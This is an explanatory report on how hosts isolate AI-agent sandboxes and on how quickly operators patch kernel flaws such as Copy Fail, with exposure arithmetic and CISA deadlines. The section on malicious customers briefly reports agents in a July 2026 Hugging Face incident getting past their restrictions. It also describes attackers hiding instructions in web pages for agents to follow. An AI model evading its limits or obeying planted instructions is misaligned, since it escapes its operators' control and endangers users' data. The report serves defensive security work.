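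gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtual machines are always safer than gVisor. They argue that the code that imitates hardware can be more complicated than a simple system call. They are defending their own design, but the four KVM escapes that researchers published between June and November 2026 support the warning. That count is no evidence that gVisor has fewer flaws than KVM.

### What stronger isolation costs

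On Google's service, a gVisor sandbox starts in less than 200 milliseconds and a microVM in one to two seconds. Google also reserves a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory for each microVM, so 100 microVMs take up 25 cores and 12.7 GiB of memory before any agent starts work.

This is a lot for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model or a user. A price comparison by the software company LogRocket uses the example of an agent with two cores that stays active for five minutes but computes for only 30 seconds. On average it uses 0.2 cores, less than Google would reserve for the microVM alone.

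But customers do not necessarily wait longer for a microVM. LogRocket measured the time from requesting a new sandbox to running a command in it. E2B's microVMs took 717 milliseconds, Daytona's sandboxes (containers by default) took 742, and Modal's gVisor sandboxes took 2,437. E2B can load a saved copy of a running sandbox in about 80 milliseconds, according to its *How it works*. Much of the rest of the 717 milliseconds is probably network delay and E2B's own processing, so the choice of isolation seems to affect speed less than how well the provider has built the rest of the service.

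Compatibility can be a bigger problem. gVisor's developers deliberately leave out specialised kernel functions, and they acknowledge that programs making many system calls may run slowly. Modal's *VM Sandboxes* lists software that needs a real Linux kernel, including some monitoring tools and the program that manages background services on most Linux systems. Modal offers selected customers full virtual machines for such software, but these machines have a fixed amount of memory and no GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on.

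Google's microVMs have no GPUs either, and Daytona's GPU sandboxes are containers. An agent that needs a GPU may therefore have to run with weaker isolation. gVisor can give sandboxes access to some GPUs, but Google warns that it does not protect against every flaw in the manufacturer's driver, so operators also have to patch the driver promptly.

| Service | Usual isolation | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
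| E2B | Firecracker microVM | – |
| Modal | gVisor | Full virtual machine for selected customers |
| Daytona | Container | Linux or Windows virtual machine |
| AWS AgentCore | MicroVM for each session | Machines in the customer's own AWS account |
| Google GKE | Container | gVisor or microVM at the customer's request |

Even Docker, the company that made containers popular, runs coding agents in microVMs in its own sandbox product.

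### What Copy Fail could do in each design

The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory so it doesn't have to read the disk each time. Copy Fail let a program change these copies. All containers on a host share them, so a change made in one container could affect the others.

**Containers.** Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) is the most informative statement from an affected provider. Daytona tested its own hosts and found that a sandbox could change files its neighbours were using, but it failed to take over the host. Theori had warned of a worse outcome, in which a tenant could become root on the host. Daytona ran its containers with Sysbox, which isolates them more strongly than usual, and this may explain the difference. However, Daytona made its attempt during a day of emergency work, so the failure is weak evidence that nobody could have succeeded.

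Daytona patched every vulnerable host or blocked the flawed part of the kernel within 12 hours of the disclosure. The fix had been public for four weeks before that, and during that time the hosts were vulnerable to anyone who had read it. Daytona reviewed its logs and found no sign of an attack. But Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, points out that the attack changes files only in memory, so a later inspection of the disk would show the originals. The logs would reveal an attack only if they had recorded other evidence of it.

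Daytona also told customers that their permanent storage was not at risk, because the flaw did not change files on disk. This is probably too reassuring, because a program that an attacker has changed in memory may be able to read the stored data of another customer who runs it.

AgentLair, a small agent host, acknowledged that it was in the high-risk group because it separated customers with containers. It planned to add gVisor or virtual machines but found them harder to justify than the immediate fixes because of their cost and complexity.

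Copy Fail affected both kinds of GKE cluster, but not containers in GKE Sandbox, according to the security bulletins in Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026). GKE Sandbox uses gVisor, which probably protected the containers because it did not offer programs the specialised function that contained the flaw.

Between 28 April and 14 May 2026, Google published at least six of these bulletins about Linux kernel flaws that could give an attacker more control of a GKE machine. None of the flaws affected GKE Sandbox. Five of the six did not affect ordinary containers in their default configuration on Autopilot, the version of GKE in which Google manages the machines, in several cases because a filter blocked system calls that an attacker would need. The exception was Copy Fail, which already had a public exploit. Google was judging its own product, but it also reported a case in June where the sandbox gave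 no protection.

**MicroVMs.** Srnka, E2B's head of engineering, claims that the flaw did not affect the company's sandboxes, and gives two reasons. The first is that each sandbox has its own kernel and its own copies of files in memory, so an attacker could change only the files in their own sandbox. The second is that E2B had never included the flawed part in the kernels it builds for agents, which outsiders can check because E2B publishes its kernel build settings.

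Srnka does not say whether E2B had patched its hosts. Patching mattered much less there than at Daytona because customers could not reach the hosts' kernels directly.

CircleCI, which runs automatic software builds, likewise told customers that nobody could use Copy Fail to reach another customer's data. It, too, had a reason to reassure them, but the claim is plausible for any service that gives each customer a separate virtual machine.

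### Malicious customers, misled agents and agents that evade limits

A malicious customer can sign up under a false name, choose when to attack and try again if the first attempt fails. Daytona paused new signups until it had secured all its hosts, so that nobody could open an account to use the published exploit. The pause could not stop someone who already had an account. An attacker who builds exploits from newly published fixes could open accounts at several services in advance and wait for a suitable flaw.

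A second danger is that an attacker can reach the machine through an honest customer's agent. The attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker can also run code without misleading the model, if the agent installs a malicious package. Pausing signups would not prevent these attacks, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the provider.

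Such an attack can cause serious harm without a kernel flaw. The agent may already have access to its user's files and passwords. Modal considers network access the greatest risk when running untrusted code, partly because a program can use it to send data out. A kernel flaw would let the attacker reach everyone else on the host as well.

LogRocket describes a weakness that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found in AgentCore. The researchers read stored personal data and login details without breaking out of the microVM. The sandbox let some network requests through, although it was supposed to have no outside access, and it had broader permissions than it needed. An up-to-date kernel would not have prevented this. AWS at first called the sandbox's behaviour intended, then fixed it in April 2026.

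An agent can also look for a way around a limit without anyone telling it to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the July 2026 incident that affected Hugging Face got past their restrictions through flaws in supporting infrastructure. Patching kernels and hypervisors would therefore not have been enough.

Google similarly advises that databases, storage drivers and other services outside GKE Sandbox need their own protection. A flaw in a storage driver could compromise the whole machine. Google's June bulletin described several flaws in containerd, the program that starts containers on GKE. These flaws took effect on the host before gVisor started, so gVisor could not block them. An attacker needed permission to start containers in the cluster to use them, which limited the danger but did not make patching containerd less important.

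### Who has to install the patches?

On a managed service, the provider patches most of the software. AWS runs the hosts and microVMs for AgentCore's standard option. The alternative, described in AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers*, runs agents on machines in the customer's own account, and AWS and the customer divide the security work differently. E2B can also run sandboxes in a customer's cloud account, but E2B still operates them, so owning the account doesn't reliably show who does the patching.

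A customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine normally has to patch its kernel. On 30 April, the cloud company Hyperstack told customers to apply the Copy Fail workaround themselves to every Linux virtual machine (*Security advisory*, 2026).

The division of patching work between provider and customer can vary even within one company's services. In *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (13 May 2026), AWS promised repaired versions of Fargate, its service for running containers without managing servers, by 15 and 19 May. On SageMaker, its machine-learning service, new training jobs would use the repaired kernel automatically from 15 May. SageMaker customers with open notebooks had to restart them to get the repaired kernel, and those with large training clusters had to update the clusters' software. Customers who managed their own Linux machines had to install the kernel update themselves.

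A customer can also overlook part of the work. E2B sets a sandbox's kernel version when the customer builds the template, so the customer has to rebuild the template to get a newer kernel. E2B lists a kernel it introduced in November 2025 as current, and templates built before then still use an even older one.

An old guest kernel can create risks inside the sandbox, though it does not directly endanger other customers. For instance, a company might run an agent as an ordinary user to keep it from reading a password. A flaw in the guest kernel could give the agent root access and let it read the password.

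People who run their own sandboxes also have to choose how to isolate them. Agent Sandbox is an open-source system that manages sandboxes on Kubernetes, and its guide *gVisor* treats gVisor as optional. Someone who skips gVisor may end up with ordinary containers, and would then need a patched kernel or another way to block a flaw like Copy Fail. Docker offered such a block in a new version of its container software while Ubuntu still had no patched kernel.

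No customer, sandbox provider or cloud company can easily check whether every layer is patched. A customer in a container can usually see the host's kernel version, but a customer in a microVM, like anyone else who rents a virtual machine, cannot. Stronger isolation therefore leaves customers more dependent on what the provider tells them. A sandbox provider that rents virtual machines knows which kernels it runs on them, but not whether the cloud company has patched the hypervisor underneath. The cloud company normally cannot tell which kernels its customers run.

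Srnka recommends asking container-based providers whether they have patched every host, how long they were exposed, and whether one customer could have changed another's files in memory. The first two questions are just as useful for providers that use microVMs. After Januscape, an E2B customer would have had good reason to ask about the company's own hosts and any hypervisor beneath them.

### Are agent hosts easier to patch than ordinary servers?

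Short sessions make restarts easier. If sandboxes last at most eight hours, an operator can empty a host in that time and restart it without interrupting anyone. When AWS repaired its training jobs, each new job could likewise start on a fixed kernel without any work by the customer.

Agents also need fewer kernel functions than general-purpose servers, so a provider can leave out code that it would otherwise have to patch. Fragnesia, a flaw related to Copy Fail, became public in May 2026. It affected GKE machines running Ubuntu but not those running Google's smaller Container-Optimized OS. Amazon Linux did not include the flawed code either. Container-Optimized OS was also unaffected by one of the two Dirty Frag flaws, because Google had left out the code containing it.

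But Google's smaller system was vulnerable to Copy Fail and to the other Dirty Frag flaw. E2B avoided Copy Fail because its engineers had judged the affected part unnecessary for agents. Providers must make many such choices before anyone knows where the next flaw will be, so a small kernel will reduce the number of urgent patches but won't eliminate the need for them.

Providers are also offering longer sessions, so the advantage of short ones is shrinking. LogRocket's comparison gives a limit of eight hours for AWS's Lambda MicroVMs and 14 days for Google's Agent Sandbox, while some providers keep paused sandboxes indefinitely. A user may want an agent to continue next week with all its files and programs still open. Saving a microVM's memory also saves its guest kernel, so the microVM may resume with the old kernel on a newly patched host.

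Google offers microVMs only on machines with nested virtualisation, the feature that Januscape required. An operator who chooses microVMs to contain ordinary kernel flaws must therefore be able to patch KVM quickly. Firecracker's developers test it only with certain versions of the host and guest kernels, so an operator who immediately adopts the newest kernel may be running an untested combination.

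Replacing a sandbox also does not update the machine underneath it, so an agent host can start thousands of new sandboxes a day on a kernel that nobody has updated for a month. Aspect, which provides machines for automatic software builds, reminded customers that a repaired system image takes effect only when they replace the machines already running.

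## What shortens the exposure, and by how much?

Blocking a flaw on every machine within a day or so avoids more than nine tenths of the exposure that a four-week patch rollout would leave. Finishing the rollout in two weeks avoids about half. But many flaws have no ready-made block, and the remedies that cover every flaw take longer or need more restarts. Hurrying also carries risks. In November 2026, the US director of national intelligence blamed urgent patching for an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA).

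### Counting machine-days

Suppose an operator has N machines. S(t) is the share of them still unpatched t days after a fix becomes public, and e is the day on which an attacker has a working exploit. The exposure is then

N × ∫ S(t) dt, from t = e onward.

Total exposure is the sum of the number of unpatched machines on each day from day e, when the exploit first exists. The unit is the machine-day, which is one machine open to an existing exploit for one day. If the operator patches N machines at an even pace over T days, the total is N × (T − e)² / (2T).

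The table applies it to an imaginary fleet of 10,000 machines. The figures are an illustration, not a measurement.

| Rollout | Exploit ready after | Exposure in machine-days |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 14 days | 35,000 |
| 28 days | Half a day | About 135,000 |
| 14 days | Half a day | About 65,000 |
| 3 days | Half a day | About 10,000 |
| 28 days, with the flaw blocked everywhere at day 1.5 | Half a day | About 10,000 |
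| 28 days, starting 10 days after the fix | Half a day | About 235,000 |

An operator who finished patching in 14 days had no exposure when an exploit took two weeks to build. If the exploit takes half a day, the same operator has 65,000 machine-days of exposure, nearly twice what an operator with a 28-day rollout had when exploits took two weeks.

Half a day is close to the 14 hours GPT-5.6 took to build the median Android kernel exploit. Attackers are also trying this method outside the laboratory. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes a November report in which Google said that criminals use language models and agents to reverse-engineer security patches. This is not evidence that they finish within hours.

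Waiting for a package can add more exposure than halving the rollout time would remove. In the last row of the table, the distribution takes ten days to publish a package, which adds 100,000 machine-days of exposure. Halving the rollout time would remove only 70,000.

If the operator overlooks 200 of the 10,000 machines for a year, those machines add about 67,000 machine-days of exposure after the rollout has officially ended, roughly as much as the entire two-week rollout.

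For agent hosts, the count probably understates the danger from the last few unpatched machines, because an attacker with an account needs to land on only one of them. If a tenth of the fleet is still unpatched and the provider assigns customers to machines at random, an attacker with ten accounts has a 65% chance of reaching at least one unpatched machine. A provider could lower this chance with little effort by placing new customers only on machines that already have the fix.

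### How many flaws are open at once

Operators deal with more than one flaw at a time. A rule from the study of queues, known as Little's law, gives the average number:

open flaws per machine = arrival rate × mean delay.

With one serious flaw a week and a mean delay of two weeks, a machine has two open flaws on average. If every fix is ready to install when it becomes public, a machine that restarts every four weeks has this mean delay, with no open flaws just after a restart and about four just before the next.

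The rate of one serious flaw a week is an assumption. The Android study produced a working exploit for one Linux flaw every 59 days on average. At that rate, the same machine would be open to an exploit about a quarter of the time.

The rule also shows that an operator who halves the delay will have just as many open flaws if the arrival rate doubles. Arrivals rose sharply in 2026. Lbath and colleagues looked at software where the age of the code is known, including the Linux kernel. Between July and October 2026, severe flaws at least ten years old came to light there at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before. Most of these flaws will never lead to an attack, but each one can still require an update.

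### How well supported are the remedies?

Operators can shorten the patch delay, reduce the number of flaws that affect them, or limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 such measures. A "strong" grade required a security benefit in large-scale use, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years, and reported by at least one source other than a company that sells the measure. A "moderate" grade required some measured result on real software from a source other than the vendor. All other evidence was graded "weak".

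| Measure | Main result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages that prevent memory errors | Such errors fell from 76% of flaws in the Android platform in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 | Strong |
| Removing unneeded code | Tailored kernels had 50% to 85% less attack surface | Moderate |
| Automatic updates | Half of the vulnerable machines had the patch after 27 days, against 41 with manual updates | Moderate |
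| AI-written patches with human review | Kernel maintainers accepted every backport that one AI agent's developers submitted | Moderate |
| Dividing software into isolated parts | Reports of one kind of flaw in Chrome fell from nine to two in six months | Moderate |
| Isolating systems that cannot be patched | Official advice, with no measured effect | Weak |
| Restricting access to AI models | In use, with no measured effect on misuse | Weak |

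Lbath and colleagues found no test of any of the 15 measures against attackers who use AI, so the grades describe how well each measure works in general. Some probably work about as well against these attackers, since no attacker can exploit code that an operator has removed from the kernel. Others depend on speed. A median of 27 days was a clear improvement when exploits took weeks, but it is a much smaller one when they take hours.

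Writing new code in safer languages, which produced Android's improvement, is the best-supported measure. It is also the least useful to an operator this year, because most of the Linux kernel is old code that an operator cannot rewrite. The list omits temporary blocks, live patching and replacing whole machines, so the evidence for those has to come from elsewhere.

### Temporary blocks

The fastest remedy, when one exists, is a setting that blocks attackers from reaching the faulty code. In *Talos*, Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017) looked for such settings for 182 flaws in six well-known programs, including the Apache web server and Microsoft Office, and found one for 25.2% of the flaws. The share ranged from 6.7% in the Squid web proxy to 54.8% in Internet Explorer.

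Many of these settings also disabled more than the vulnerable code. For example, a flaw in the lighttpd web server affected one method of checking passwords, but the only available workaround disabled every kind of login.

If the imaginary operator can block only 25.2% of flaws, halving its rollout time reduces exposure more than blocking does. Blocking those flaws on every machine by day 1.5 and patching the rest over 28 days would leave an average exposure of about 104,000 machine-days per flaw, compared with 65,000 if every flaw were patched over 14 days. Blocks would have to exist for about 56% of flaws to save as much as the faster rollout.

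Huang and colleagues tried to raise the share by generating blocks automatically. Their tool, Talos, finds a program's existing error-handling code and makes the program run it instead of the vulnerable function, as if the operation had failed. The blocks stopped all 11 real attacks that the researchers tried on five server programs. From a sample of 320 generated blocks, they estimated that the method could neutralise 75.1% of potential flaws, and that in 71.3% of those cases users would lose no more functionality than with an ordinary workaround. Multiplying the two gives about 54% of potential flaws, close to the break-even point above.

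None of this was measured on kernels. Operators may do better there because they can switch off many optional parts of Linux. A company with its own kernel engineers can also write a block where no setting exists, as Cloudflare did for Copy Fail in about a day. But operators may also do worse, because an unexpected error deep in the kernel can stop the whole machine, while a program that fails safely affects only itself.

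A block also doesn't protect a machine until its operator knows which part to block. Operators learn that from a public warning, which for Copy Fail came four weeks after the fix, so an attacker who read the fix on the first day could have had four weeks to build an exploit and use it.

### Live patching

Live patching could shorten the rollout from weeks to days, because it removes the wait for a restart. Google had live-patched all its affected hosts by the day after Zapscape became public. The method works best when the fix is small.

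Live patching fails when the repair changes how the kernel arranges its data, because the new code would misread data already in memory in the old arrangement. *AutoPatch* (2024), which describes a tool that generates live patches for small devices, gives an idea of how common such cases are. Of 62 official patches for known flaws in those devices' operating systems and libraries, only two changed a data structure or a related definition. The tool's developers judged that it could fix 56 of the 62 flaws. Some of the remaining patches were too large, because they altered many functions at once.

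If an operator could live-patch nine flaws in ten by day 1.5 and had to restart machines over 28 days to fix the tenth, the average exposure would be about 22,000 machine-days. Relying on ready-made workarounds, which exist for a quarter of flaws, would leave far more exposure. But the systems in the *AutoPatch* test are tiny compared with Linux, so the share of server kernel flaws that can be live-patched could be quite different. DigitalOcean, for example, could not use its live patch for Januscape on its oldest kernels.

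Another method avoids the problem of changed data by replacing the entire kernel. Software freezes the running programs, saves their state, starts the new kernel and restores the programs. *Runtime Software Patching* (2022), a survey, found only a few studies of this approach and described the testing as costly and tedious.

Live patching also conflicts with a useful defence, which is to lock the kernel's code while it runs so that attackers can't change it. The lock prevents the operator from changing the code too. *Neverland* (2019) proposes processor features that lock the code. A cloud company could still live-patch its customers' virtual machines, but it would have to restart a host to repair the host's protected kernel, and host restarts disturb the most people. OVHcloud faced a similar choice with Januscape and kept its protections.

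### Automatic updates and replacing machines

In data on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, published in 2015 or earlier, patching half the machines took 27 days with automatic updates and 41 days with manual ones. That reduction of a third is worth having, but it still left half the machines unpatched after almost four weeks. For kernel patches, an operator would also have to automate the restart.

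Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether more frequent releases help. Canonical's weekly schedule for Ubuntu is therefore reasonable to try, but nobody has yet shown its effect on patched machines. Lbath and colleagues advise operators to install updates by default and measure how long they take to deploy them, but label this advice as their own deduction.

Some operators always replace machines instead of patching them in place. They build a new image with the current kernel, start new machines from it, move the work over and delete the old machines. If the imaginary fleet replaced every machine within seven days of each fix, the exposure would be about 30,000 machine-days. A missed machine is also easier to spot, because any machine older than a week is overdue.

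Replacing machines suits agent hosts with short sessions, but it still requires spare capacity. Replacing 10,000 machines in a week means starting more than 1,400 new ones a day while the old ones finish their work. If the image is out of date, every new machine starts with the old kernel and its flaw. Estimates of how much replacement reduces exposure in real fleets still rest largely on arithmetic like this.

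### Removing parts of the kernel

A smaller kernel reduces how often new flaws affect the machine, rather than how long they take to patch. The protection is in place before anyone discovers a flaw, so it also works against zero-days and exploits that take minutes to build.

The 50% to 85% range that Lbath and colleagues cite comes from a 2013 study of kernels tailored to a particular use. If flaws were spread evenly over the code attackers can reach, cutting that code by this much would reduce a fleet's serious flaws from one a week to one every two to seven weeks. With a two-week patch delay, each machine would have between 0.3 and one open flaw instead of two.

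*MultiK* (2019), which builds specialised kernels for individual programs, examined which known flaws this specialisation would remove. Flaws in rarely used code had a good chance of disappearing, but those in functions that nearly every program needs were likely to remain in all the specialised kernels. How much an operator benefits therefore depends on where the next flaws turn up, and attackers would presumably concentrate on the code that everyone keeps.

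Arges and colleagues write that, after Copy Fail, Cloudflare will look for unused kernel modules and features to remove from its builds. The company had not expected one of its services to need the flawed part, so it also plans to keep better records of which services use which kernel functions. An operator without such records risks breaking customers' programs whenever it removes a module or feature.

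AI may make removing code easier. Lbath and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic used its own model to remove a fifth of the OpenSSH code that someone can reach before logging in. That result comes from the model's developer, and OpenSSH is much smaller than the kernel.

### Backports written by AI

A fleet of 10,000 machines that waits four weeks for a backport can build up 275,000 machine-days of exposure before its rollout starts. That is about twice the exposure during the whole 28-day rollout, so a tool that produced backports on the first day would help more than almost anything an operator could do alone.

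Backporting also suits automation unusually well, because the original patch already shows what a correct repair does and the tool only has to transfer it to older code. *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a review of how Linux developers find and repair kernel bugs, calls backporting the one mature task in automated kernel repair. An earlier program, FixMorph, which derives a rule from the mainline patch and applies it to the old version, backported 75% of 350 patches correctly. Language models now seem to do at least as well, judging by the agent whose submitted kernel backports were all accepted by maintainers, though its developers submitted only those they thought good enough.

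Writing a new repair is harder. Bai and colleagues gave AI systems 80 kernel crashes for which the human developers' first fix had needed revision. The best system repaired five, an agent based on OpenAI's Codex 5.6 repaired four, and one based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 repaired three. Even a model that was told which functions to change repaired only two.

These results understate what the best systems can do now. Bai and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and, at that scale, could not let the models compile and test their repairs. OpenAI's agents, which did test their findings, later wrote patches for the flaws in OpenAI's collection of 948. But the contrast with backporting makes sense, because many of the rules a kernel repair must follow, such as the order in which different parts of the code lock shared data, are not written down anywhere.

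People still have to review the result. A kernel fix that needs backporting typically goes to about four older versions, and each version's maintainers have limited time. Lbath and colleagues found that when programmes send large numbers of flaw reports to outside maintainers, only 5% to 26% of the reported flaws had been fixed. They recommend that funders pay for review, patches and backports before paying for more findings.

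The developers finished the missing backports for Copy Fail within a day once the disclosure drew attention to them. A faster, automatic backporting tool would therefore have helped only if it had started without anyone having to ask.

### What haste costs

Security fixes sometimes fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. In the kernel data of Bai and colleagues, at least 4.1% of fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. Developers can need several tries even without a deadline. Nine of the 21 flaws whose history Huang and colleagues could follow took two to six attempts to fix.

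Some incomplete fixes stay unnoticed for years. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) scanned the patches for 1,615 Linux CVE records and found two that were incomplete. One fix left out a single type of processor. The other left out some drivers, which developers later repaired in an ordinary bug fix without a new CVE record, so an operator who follows only those records would have missed the repair. This rate is much lower than the older study's 7%, but the scan looked for cases that nobody had yet noticed or recorded, while the older study counted failures in general.

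Waiting a week to test a patch is a poor defence against an incomplete fix. The patched machine runs normally, so testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, and the fleet accumulates up to 70,000 machine-days of exposure in the meantime.

**Updates that break machines.** Testing is much better at catching updates that stop a machine from starting or disrupt a program. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of automated security updates for the libraries that programs depend on, in which 3% of the updates broke the program's build. Kernel restarts can also fail. At the rate OVHcloud saw on its first night, between 33 and 50 of 10,000 hosts would not come back by themselves. Most of them would probably have failed at their next restart anyway, but a quick rollout concentrates those failures in a few days, when the staff who repair machines are busiest.

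A short trial keeps most of the gain from a fast rollout. If the imaginary operator tests the new kernel on a few machines for two days and then patches the rest over the next 14 days, the exposure is about 85,000 machine-days, compared with 65,000 without the trial. That is still 50,000 fewer than with the 28-day rollout.

Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and that a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and some Apple services and an NSA network for classified information failed the next day.

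Only the NSA's outage has a stated link to urgent patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems, including at the NSA, to "not come back up". The agency said only that the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true, since operators often install urgent patches during planned maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also write that the PHP repairs caused limited outages and delays elsewhere.

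The other cases are weak evidence against fast patching. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix. It had begun installing the fix in the summer, and months of rollout had not exposed the defect. Microsoft said AI did not cause the failure, but it did not say whether the fix was for security. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected.

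The November outages show how much damage a bad update can do, and machine-days don't measure that damage. An operator who shortens a rollout from 28 days to three reduces the chance of an attack but increases the chance that a faulty update reaches thousands of customers before anyone notices. The slower pace may well be right for an ordinary office system behind several other defences, but each day of exposure matters more for a machine that runs strangers' code.

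### Shorter official deadlines

In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA shortened the patching deadlines for civilian federal agencies by issuing a directive, BOD 26-04, that replaced the earlier rules. CISA (2026) wrote that AI may further narrow the time between a patch's release and possible exploitation.

The old rule gave agencies 14 days for most flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months for those with older identifiers. The new deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine over the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives total or partial control. Tenable, which sells tools for this work, describes the resulting deadlines in its guide *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

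| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | The flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | The flaw is not yet in the catalogue, but an attack on an internet-facing machine can be automated and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue |
| 60 days | An attack can be automated, but the machine is not exposed and the attacker gains only partial control |
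| Next scheduled upgrade | None of the four conditions applies |

The directive also relaxes some deadlines. When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's records, about 1% of cases fell under the three-day limit and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An operator who replaces every machine weekly would install those deferred fixes within days anyway, but a company that rebuilds its servers only every few years would go without them for that long.

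Three days is a demanding limit for kernels, since the imaginary operator would have to restart about 3,300 machines a day. If each machine is out of service for four hours, about 560 would be offline at any moment, compared with 60 in a 28-day rollout. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk Based Vulnerability Management*, calls the limit "extremely aggressive" and notes that it assumes a patch or mitigation already exists. Agencies running Ubuntu 24.04 would have had no patched kernel in the first three days after Copy Fail's disclosure.

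A bigger weakness is when the three-day limit starts. For a local kernel flaw on a machine without a public address, it applies only once the flaw is in the catalogue, which requires evidence of real attacks. CISA listed Copy Fail about a month after the fix entered mainline. An attacker who had built an exploit from the fix in half a day would have had that month, plus three days, to use it. The question about internet access also suits agent hosts poorly, because a host can be unreachable from outside and still run programs for anyone with an account.

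The required check for a break-in matters even after patching, because an attacker who got in before the restart may still have stolen passwords or another way back in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, agencies should identify affected machines within two hours, then save the contents of memory before they patch, and finish a report within 72 hours. Saving memory first matters for kernel patches because the restart that installs the fix also erases memory. With a flaw like Copy Fail, which changed files only in memory, an operator who restarts first may destroy the only evidence of an attack.

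The full set of deadlines takes effect on 7 December 2026, but CISA imposed a short one before then. It gave agencies until 29 October to deal with PHP flaws that attackers were exploiting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). The deadline fell eight days after PHP's developers released the fixes.

Cloud companies that serve the US government face the same timetable. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies their services, had planned to make its new rules for handling flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until 2028. After the directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the start date forward to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. Providers that don't follow the rules after that lose their certification. FedRAMP considers monthly scans insufficient, though most certified services relied on them, and providers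 must now assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise.

Under FedRAMP, a provider doesn't have to install the full fix within three days if it limits the flaw so that nobody can automate the attack or reach the flaw over the internet. A well-tested kernel block could therefore give a provider time to restart its hosts at a safer pace.
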